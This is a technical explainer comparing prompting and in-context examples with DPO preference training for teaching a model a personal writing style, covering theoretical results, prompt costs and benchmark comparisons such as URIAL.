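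A rule stated by a model can also omit information that the model uses when it works directly from examples. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of artificial categories. Each item had seven or eight attributes, at most four of which determined the label, and the examples were enough to identify the rule. The models labelled new items correctly 67% to 83% of the time. When the models instead stated a rule and the researchers applied it, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules included nearly every attribute, relevant or not. Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers did not reliably help.

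A specification for Sam could go wrong in the same way, requiring an apology and a contraction when he only wanted brevity. The filter in step 5 should catch some of these extra rules. The loss is also probably smaller for writing, because language models are far more familiar with tone and brevity than with arbitrary combinations of attributes. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state such rules, its success rate on new categories of the same kind rose from zero to 97%, so the weakness is not built into language models.

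### The prompt as evidence

The leading explanation of in-context learning treats the prompt as evidence. Training exposes a model to text from many tasks and writers, and the examples in a prompt indicate which one the model should continue. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed this account in 2021. If $t$ is a possible task or writer and $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the examples, Bayes' rule gives

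$$p(t \mid e_1, \dots, e_N) \propto p(t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(e_n \mid t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the prior, the probability of that writer before any examples, and each example multiplies it by how likely that writer was to produce such a text. Suppose the only two candidates are a brisk writer and a formal one, and each of Sam's emails is four times as likely to come from the brisk one. The probability of the brisk writer then depends on the number of examples and on the prior:

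| Examples | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 72% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 87% |

The first examples in a prompt have little effect, the next few change the output, and later ones add almost nothing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this pattern to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The fitted model's predictions on held-out data correlated with the real answers at 0.98.

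The account has good support in controlled settings, where researchers know all the candidate tasks. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result concerns an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial text, and does not prove that models treat arbitrary prompts this way. Bigelow and colleagues' test used questions with a few fixed answers, which are much simpler than an email.

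In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) proved a bound on how far a model's predictions can be from those for the intended task. When the number of examples $N$ is large enough, the error is at most $\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$. Here $\alpha$ measures how well each example separates the intended task from its closest alternative, $\beta$ covers influences such as the prior, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the real model and the ideal predictor. More examples shrink the first term but not necessarily the second. The result assumes that training covered the task. If Sam writes like nobody in the training data, the theorem does not guarantee that adding more of his emails to the prompt will make the model reproduce his style.

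### Attention as an implicit weight update

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. A feed-forward layer with fixed weights then transforms that vector. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that putting examples in the prompt has exactly the same effect as leaving them out and changing the feed-forward weights.

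Let $a$ be the attention layer's output without the examples, $a + \delta$ its output with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. Then

$$W(a + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The equation holds because $a^{\top}a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$, so $\Delta W\,a$ is $W\delta$. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank 1, the same as the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Unlike an adapter, which stays the same for every token, $\Delta W$ depends on $a$ and so changes from token to token. A single fixed change to the weights can therefore generally only approximate the effect of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues computed such an approximation for a one-layer model that fits linear relationships. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the exact result to a block modelled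 on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

The mathematics is correct, but it can't explain why trained models learn the right thing from examples, because the equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model that learns nothing from examples. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive implied updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, but acknowledge that this form is largely a matter of algebra. They have some evidence of a closer link. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the implied updates pointed in similar directions to those from real fine-tuning on the same examples and reduced the error in similar ways.

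Evidence from a real language model gives less support to the idea that in-context learning works like gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two in LLaMA-7B and found that they changed the model's output probabilities differently. The fine-tuning in these comparisons used correct answers and no rejected ones, so none of this work shows that a prompt full of preference pairs acts like a DPO update.

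### Format, instructions or examples

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took the URIAL prompt apart to see which of its contents made a base model behave like an assistant. They separated the format (the markers that distinguish questions from answers), the system prompt and the three examples, and tried every combination on Llama 2 base models of three sizes. GPT-4o scored the responses to 200 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. The average scores were:

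| Contents of the prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, system prompt and examples | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System prompt only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| None | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

Every prompt with examples scored higher than every prompt without them, even when the smallest model had the examples and the largest did not. When a prompt included examples, its other parts made little difference. The largest model scored 1.74 with only the system prompt because, for 161 of the 200 requests, it repeated the word "Query:" instead of answering.

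With the full prompt, the largest base model also scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. The chat model was still better at multi-turn conversations and at following precise instructions. On a test of precise instruction following, the chat model averaged 45.5%, compared with 31.1% for the base model with the standard URIAL prompt.

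These results are for base models from 2023, which needed examples partly to get them to answer at all. Current instruction-tuned models answer without examples and follow written rules far better, so examples probably have a smaller advantage over instructions now. The test also measured general helpfulness, not one person's taste.

### Choice and order of examples

Small changes to the examples can greatly affect the output. When Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with GPT-4's, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50. They traced part of the drop to the loss of one sentence, "I cannot assist with that request", from the answer to a harmful request. GPT-4's answer offered advice without an explicit refusal, and adding the sentence to it raised the score to 3.88. GPT-4's longer examples also lengthened the model's answers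 to harmful requests from 95 words to 282. The largest model was much less sensitive to the examples, and no swap changed its overall score by more than 0.07.

The evidence account helps explain which examples work. Tong and colleagues note that the pairs "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia, Sydney" and "Turkey, Istanbul" fit only the largest-city rule. In an experiment on matching countries to sports, they gave Qwen3-235B eight examples. It answered 20% of new questions correctly when the examples fitted several rules, and 60% when they pointed to one.

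Draft A has the same problem as the Tokyo and Paris examples. It is both short and apologetic, so it doesn't show which quality Sam prefers, and five more emails like it wouldn't either. If he mainly wants brevity, he should add a short email that doesn't apologise, and perhaps a long one that does, labelled as rejected.

The wording around the examples should also stay consistent. Tong and colleagues gave the same model addition problems written with the wrong sign, such as a multiplication sign between numbers followed by their sum. When the sign was always the same, the model's predictions stabilised as examples accumulated. When the sign varied between examples, the predictions still fluctuated with nearly 50 examples. An odd label does little harm if Sam uses it every time, but calling the same kind of email "brief", "informal" and "quick" in his archive may make the model's output less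 reliable.

The order of the examples makes no difference in the evidence account's formula, because a product is the same in any order. Real models depart from this ideal and do respond to order. Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to the order of examples. Sam can try a few orders on emails he has already written and keep the one that works best, although with a small test set it may have done best by chance.

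### The pull of earlier training

Instruction-tuned models have a style of their own, and a few examples may not override it. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks where the right answer depends on the examples, such as predicting one person's opinions. They distinguish this kind of task, which also includes writing an email in somebody's own style, from tasks where examples bring out a skill the model already has. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On free-text tasks, the tuned models gave the real text a lower probability in 117 of 144 comparisons and a higher one in 2. But on ordinary tests of ability, tuning improved results more often than it worsened them.

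Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that instruction tuning creates very strong priors. The second column of probabilities in the table of brisk and formal writers illustrates this. If training makes the brisk writer a hundred times less likely at the start, Sam needs three or four more emails to reach the same probability. Sorensen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they measured predictions, not whether readers like the text. The explanation fits with Dierking and colleagues' finding that preference training made models harder to steer with explicit instructions. Sorensen and colleagues also found that training a base model on many tasks of this kind was a partial remedy, because it kept the model about as responsive to examples as before and sometimes made it more so.

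*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on imitating everyday writers, giving them five samples by one author and a summary of a new text to write. Across about 400 authors, the output again often drifted towards a generic tone, more so for blogs and forum posts than for emails and news. More samples brought only limited gains. On the evidence account, the extra samples should have helped unless they were uninformative or the author's style lay outside what the model could produce. The study picked its samples at random, so more carefully chosen ones might have done better.

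### The cost of a longer prompt

English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 300-word specification adds roughly 400 tokens to every request, or 400 million over a million requests. Examples usually add more. The table uses an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens.

| Added to each request | Tokens per request | Tokens per million requests | Cost | Cost if cached at a tenth of the price |
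|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-word specification | 400 | 400 million | $400 | $40 |
| URIAL's three examples, about 780 words | 1,040 | 1.04 billion | $1,040 | $104 |
| Five emails of 300 words | 2,000 | 2 billion | $2,000 | $200 |
| Five pairs of such emails | 4,000 | 4 billion | $4,000 | $400 |

Short texts reverse the comparison. Draft A is 19 words long, so five emails like it add fewer tokens than the specification.

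The last column shows the effect of prompt caching. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them, usually charging less for those tokens. With the discount in the table, five cached emails cost less than an uncached specification. The opening text must be identical, so the examples have to come before the new request. Retrieved examples change with each request and mostly lose the benefit. Caches also expire after a period without use, and some services cache only prompts above a minimum length, which a 400-token specification may not reach. Caching doesn't free any space in the prompt, and the model still has to attend to the stored text as it writes.

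DPO replaces this running cost with an initial one. If a training run costs $100, the uncached specification costs more than training after 250,000 requests, and the cached one after 2.5 million. This leaves out the cost of collecting judgements and any extra charge for running a customised model. At twenty emails a day, Sam would need 34 years to reach 250,000 requests, but a company that sends millions of automated messages could recover the cost of training quickly.

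### Revision, inspection and closed models

For most individual users, the price of tokens matters less than how easily they can change the result. Sam can delete "Apologise once", see how the next draft changes, and put the line back if he dislikes the difference. To change a demonstration, he has to find or write a different email, which takes longer but still needs no training run.

Readable rules also let people spot preferences they would rather not teach the model. Findeis and colleagues tested the rule "choose the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on two large sets of human choices. In each set, it correctly predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to. Someone who finds such a rule in a specification can delete it, whereas DPO would have trained the model on the preference without showing it to anyone. The model may not follow the written rules, so Sam still has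 to check the emails.

A prompt needs no access to the weights, so Sam can also keep using it when he changes models, even if the new one is closed. Findeis and colleagues gave rules written by GPT-4o to judges from Anthropic's Claude family, which used them better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but somewhat less well than GPT-4o itself.

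## What mathematical analysis shows about the two methods

Researchers can sometimes work out, without training a model, where a training method would end up if it ran forever. For DPO, this work explains why the beta parameter can fail to keep a model near its starting point, and why a small majority among annotators can determine almost all the output. There is less theory about prompts, and much of it concerns which outputs a prompt can produce. All these results rest on simplifying assumptions that real models only partly meet.

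### One label per pair

Preference datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair. Suppose 80% of Sam's clients would prefer Draft A to Draft B, but Sam asks only one of them. Whichever draft that client picks will have a 100% win rate in the data. If he asked three clients, they would still all pick the same draft 52% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference between the two rewards. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal DPO model then never writes the rejected draft, whatever the value of beta, because an infinite difference divided by beta is still infinite. Beta affects only how training approaches this optimum. The margin is beta times the change in the log-odds of the two drafts, and the training signal has nearly gone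 once the margin reaches 5. That takes a change of 5 with beta at 1, and a change of 50 with beta at 0.1. A larger beta therefore makes training slow down sooner, but the loss still has no minimum.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a repair. It maximises the share of comparisons that the model's responses would win, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. A share cannot exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer call for an infinite gap. The loss is

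$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $h$ is the change in log-odds, and $\tau$ (tau) takes the place of beta. The target for $h$ is 0.5 when tau is 1, and 5 when tau is 0.1. The loss rises again if $h$ goes past the target. The table gives Draft A's share of the final output when the reference model gives the two drafts equal probability.

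| Labels that favour Draft A | DPO, beta 1 | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, tau 1 | IPO, tau 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 99.3% |

Beta and tau are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare values down each column. Only tau still makes a difference in the last row.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible responses and one judgement of each pair. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all the probability on the winner at every value of tau they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting point when tau was large. They left language models to future work, and the result probably holds less strictly for them. In the toy problem, each response has its own adjustable probability. A language model uses the same weights for every pair, so if some clients chose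 brief emails and others chose formal ones, their conflicting labels would restrain the model much as repeated labels on a single pair would. The model can make the gap between winner and loser infinite for every pair only by memorising individual texts.

Early stopping also hides the problem. A typical run makes one or a few passes through the data with a tiny learning rate, and ends while the margins are still modest. This restrains the model, but the amount of restraint then depends partly on the number of updates, so two runs with the same beta can produce very different models. The falling win rates that Pipano and colleagues saw over four passes are consistent with this. RLHF has some extra protection because, in practice, its separate reward model underfits and so gives finite rewards even to unanimous pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*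 (2024) likewise says that DPO loses a source of restraint by not having a reward model.

According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO controls only the relative likelihood of two responses, so both can still become less likely together. IPO's bounded target also does not guarantee better text. In the comparison of losses described earlier, models that had been through only SFT did slightly worse after IPO than after DPO.

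### How a small majority takes over

Now suppose that Sam collects enough labels to reveal the true split, and that 60% of clients prefer Draft A. The fitted reward gap is then finite, at $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$. For a majority share $p$, the optimal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model is equally likely to write either draft, the trained model writes Draft A 60% of the time when beta is 1, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes Draft A 98.3% of the time.

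Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent formula for both RLHF and DPO. They note that practitioners usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's split to a power between 10 and 100. At a beta of 0.01, a 51% majority gets about 98% of the output.

This is awkward, because Rafailov and colleagues give the preservation of variety as one purpose of the penalty on leaving the reference model. Slocum and colleagues trace the trouble to the fact that the penalty combines two quantities:

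$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the model's own output is. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how unlikely that output is under the reference model. Beta multiplies both, so a trainer who lowers it to let the model change its habits also lowers the reward for variety. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, alpha, and keeps beta for the cross-entropy. The optimal odds become

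$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Ordinary DPO is the case where alpha equals beta. With alpha at 1 and a reference model that produces both drafts equally often, the output matches the 60/40 split. Ordinary DPO with beta at 1 would also match it, but would keep nearly all of any imbalance in the reference model. If the reference model produces Draft B a thousand times as often as Draft A, DPO with beta at 1 produces Draft A only 0.15% of the time, while Soft Preference Learning with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1 produces it 43% of the time.

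Whether amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 60% of annotators spot the better text and the rest make mistakes, a model that matches the split writes the worse text 40% of the time, while amplification works like a majority vote. Rafailov and colleagues argue similarly that a model should know of a misconception that half the population believes, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that may have been random error. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best values of alpha lay between beta and 1, and quality fell at higher values. The case for amplification is weaker for style, because nobody gains when a model drops one of two synonyms that annotators like almost equally.

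The formula describes a model at the end of training on well-measured preferences. Stopping early amplifies those preferences less, while memorising individual labels can shift the model further, in whichever direction those labels happen to favour. An effect close to the predicted one occurs in real models. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, a tendency to favour female names led to signatures that were almost all female.

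If Sam instead used SFT, training a model on only the chosen drafts, 60% of the examples would be Draft A and 40% Draft B, and a perfect fit would reproduce that mixture. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) bound the error when the fit is imperfect. They measure variety by the chance that two independent responses are the same, which is 0.52 for the 60/40 mixture and 0.97 for DPO's 98.3% version. For SFT, the gap between the model's figure and the target's is at most the square root of the divergence between the two distributions, so it shrinks to zero as the fit improves. More preference data would not shrink DPO's gap, because that gap comes from the objective.

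In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the target for the pairs. They specify the odds that the model should keep between several good answers, instead of naming one winner. They tested this on navigation, puzzle and shopping tasks, where software can check success, so it is unclear how well the method would work for prose.

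Prompts can also amplify a majority preference. In the rule-compiling procedure of Findeis and colleagues, "choose the shorter email" would pass the filter if it were right on 60 pairs in 100 and wrong on 40. A model that faithfully follows the resulting instruction writes a short email every time, though Sam can at least see the rule and soften it.

### What pooled labels add up to

Combining people's choices raises a further problem when there are three or more responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. The term comes from a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any values. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany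 and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showing that the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference model.

Suppose Sam adds a compromise.

> **Draft C.** Dear Dana, the report will reach you on Thursday instead of Tuesday. I apologise for the delay. Kind regards, Sam

A hundred clients rank the three drafts:

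| Clients | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | C | B |
| 45 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

Clients prefer Draft C to each of the other drafts by 55 to 45, while A and B tie, so C has the highest Borda count. The fitted reward gap between C and each of the others is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the three drafts equal probability, the DPO-trained model produces Draft C 79% of the time, although only 10% of clients rank it first.

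That could be a sensible compromise or a poor one, and the labels are not enough to tell which. Suppose the 90 clients who favour A or B would score their favourite 10 out of 10 and their last choice 0. Draft C has the highest average score of the three if they would give it a 9 and the lowest if they would give it a 1, but their choices are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

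They also proved that the two rankings agree when the differences between annotators act like random noise that affects every response in the same way. The rankings can disagree when some people care far more than others. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most students but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

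DPO's ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally common types of user and three responses. The top response changed when the third response's share of the sampled alternatives rose from 2% to 4%, even though users' preferences had not changed. Using survey answers from 5,101 people about buying an electric car, they found a similar reversal after a larger shift in sampling. This matters in practice when a model generates the pairs, because the responses it tends to produce determine which comparisons annotators see.

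The effect also appears in trained reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no information about which criterion each annotator had used. They then tested the model on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Estimating a range of rewards for each response and judging by the low end of the range cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

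Other remedies require some information about who supplied each label. Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels known to come from the same person allow a partial correction to DPO's loss. If every type of user labels every pair, there is a loss that finds the best model for the average user, but it can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants that infer groups of annotators from the data, or that train for the group the model serves worst. If Sam knows which clients like which style, he can avoid pooling by keeping a separate prompt or adapter for each group.

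In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. For DPO and RLHF, this ratio can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their tastes more closely, or even be unbounded, depending on how the pairs were sampled. For Nash learning, which looks for a model whose responses win at least half of head-to-head comparisons against any rival's, the ratio grows only linearly. These bounds are for the least favourable population, which an ordinary group of annotators may not resemble.

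*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to a model's limited capacity from errors due to the Bradley–Terry assumption, which gives each text a single score. A larger model and more data do not remove the second kind of error. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The scores then imply odds of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ in favour of A over C, or 69%. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three numbers, even though all three are consistent with the order A, B, C.

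Wills and colleagues also show that a correct DPO ranking is weak evidence of what the model will write. A low loss means that training has usually raised the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference model. Suppose people prefer Draft A, but the reference model writes Draft B 99 times for every Draft A. If training made the odds of Draft A five times better, the trained model would still write Draft B about 95% of the time.

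### Which outputs a prompt can reach

DPO's ideal solution reweights the reference model's responses. Given the right rewards, it can produce any mixture of responses that the reference model could already write. A prompt works differently, and Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, give a formula for it. They use a second language model, the *prompter*, to rewrite each request $x$ as a new prompt $x'$ with probability $\rho(x' \mid x)$. The frozen model $\pi_F$ then answers the new prompt:

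$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \rho(x' \mid x)\, \pi_F(y \mid x')$$

In-context learning can only produce a mixture of the outputs the frozen model already gives under different prompts. Suppose that "be brief" makes the model write Drafts A, B and C 70%, 10% and 20% of the time, and "be formal" makes it write them 5%, 80% and 15% of the time. Alternating between these two instructions, in any proportion, will produce Draft C between 15% and 20% of the time, whereas DPO could raise its share to 99%.

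A better prompt could too, so the limit depends on every prompt that somebody might try. The limit hardly matters for a single request, because Sam could paste in Draft C and ask the model to copy it. It matters when one prompt has to serve thousands of requests whose ideal answers nobody has written. Reweighting also has a limit when beta is fixed. A reward gap of 3 at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{13}$, which is still too little to make a long text likely if the model would almost never write it unprompted. A demonstration can make such a text likely by giving the model a different kind of text to continue.

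Trivedi and colleagues bound the difference in average reward between an ideally fine-tuned model $\pi^*$ and the best prompter $\rho^*$:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; r_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}\, d_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi^*, \pi_F\big) \;+\; r_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}\, d_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x), \pi_F(\cdot \mid x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0\big]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to any set of responses. The first term is the distance between the fine-tuned model and the frozen one, which no prompter can reduce. The second measures how much the answers vary when the starting prompter $\rho_0$ rewrites the request. The third lowers the bound as training moves the prompter away from $\rho_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty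 for that movement.

This is an upper limit on the gap, so a large value doesn't show that prompting is worse. Suppose Draft A earns a reward of 1 and Draft B earns 0. If the frozen model writes each draft half the time and the fine-tuned model writes Draft A 98.3% of the time, the first term is 0.483. But if adding the words "be brief" makes the frozen model write Draft A 99% of the time, its average reward is slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's. This can happen because the gap measures only reward, while the fine-tuned model also had to stay close to its reference model.

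The best prompter has the same form as DPO's solution, with prompts in place of responses. It multiplies each prompt's starting probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt. With a small $\lambda$, the prompter settles on a single prompt, but the answers can still vary because the frozen model samples them at random.

### Learning a ranking inside the prompt

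A prompt with labelled pairs could, in principle, make a model carry out something like preference training while processing the prompt. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can have weights that do this, on a task much simpler than writing. The query and the responses are vectors, and a response earns more reward the closer it is to a hidden linear function of the query. The prompt contains several responses with their rewards, but not the right answer.

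For two responses, a single attention layer with two heads can reproduce one step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss. One head picks out the response with the higher reward. The other averages both responses, with more weight on the one nearer the current guess. The difference between their outputs moves the guess towards the better response. For a ranking of $N$ responses, the construction needs $N-1$ transformer blocks, because each block finds the best remaining response and removes it from the list. A model with 32 blocks could therefore perform only one step on a ranking of at most 33 responses.

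Wang and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data of this kind, and the models learned to improve on noisy responses when the rewards were fairly accurate. Wrong rewards made the results worse, as wrong labels do in ordinary training. These findings don't show that a commercial language model treats Sam's pairs in the same way. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Shen and colleagues found clear differences between in-context learning and gradient descent in LLaMA-7B.

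### Wrong lessons without a training loss

A prompted model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. No optimiser trains on the same preference pair thousands of times to widen the margin between its two responses, so in-context learning has no counterpart to the ever-growing gap that Azar and colleagues describe. On the evidence account of in-context learning, a demonstration multiplies the odds of each candidate style only once, by a fixed factor.

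A model can still infer the wrong preference from a prompt, because a few examples fit many rules. Drafts A and B differ in at least five ways: length, apology, contraction, stock opening and sign-off. Sam's choice could reflect any combination of these, which makes 31 possible explanations. If a wrong explanation matched his choices only half the time, eight new pairs would almost certainly rule it out. But features of writing tend to occur together. If the apologetic email is also the shorter one in 90% of pairs, "prefer apologies" has a 43% chance of matching Sam's choices in all eight random pairs, even if he cares only about length. DPO has the same problem with the same pairs. It usually has more pairs, but the extra ones help only if they include cases where the features don't occur together.

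Sam can also overfit without changing any weights, by searching for a good prompt. Suppose he writes 20 prompts that are all exactly as good as his current one, and compares each with it on ten emails. The chance that at least one of them wins eight or more of the ten comparisons is about two in three. If he keeps that prompt, it will probably do no better than his current one on a fresh set of emails.

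## Model-judged experiments that compare the two methods directly

Since 2023, researchers have compared prompting with preference training on real requests, nearly always using a judge model or a reward model instead of human readers. The early experiments tested whether a good prompt could turn a base model into a usable assistant without further training. Later experiments, which are closer to the choice Sam faces, start with a model that already follows requests and test whether a prompt or a round of DPO improves it more.

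### Prompted base models against tuned assistants

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model an average of nine demonstrations with each request, retrieved from an archive of 9,716 prompts with answers by GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons without demonstrations and 78.4% with them. The same-sized Llama 2 chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF on an estimated three million examples, won 84.1%.

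The method used nine examples at a time, against three million, but the nine changed with every request, so it needed the whole archive. Randomly chosen demonstrations achieved about three quarters of the gain, with a win rate of 62.9%. The demonstrations could also conflict. When Han asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, the model sometimes declined and sometimes insulted the user. Han suspects this was because GPT-3.5-turbo had refused two of the five most similar prompts in the archive and answered the other three normally.

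URIAL uses three fixed examples and needs no archive. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, its designers, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), compared Llama 2 with its chat version token by token. The chat model chose the base model's most likely next token at 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank". If tuning mainly changes style, a few examples in the right style might have the same effect, so they wrote URIAL's answers in the manner of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary.

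GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored responses to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official tuned version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Llama 2 chat. The smallest Llama 2 averaged 4.33 with URIAL, against 4.47 for its chat version, but only 3.18 when the examples in its prompt were plainly written.

These results did not hold up well on newer models or in longer conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark that asks a follow-up to each question. GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

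| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher only on first answers, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already used. Its follow-up answers were probably weak because every URIAL example stops after one answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's score.

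Some of URIAL's success also came from its sampling settings, which always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared to 7.00 under URIAL.

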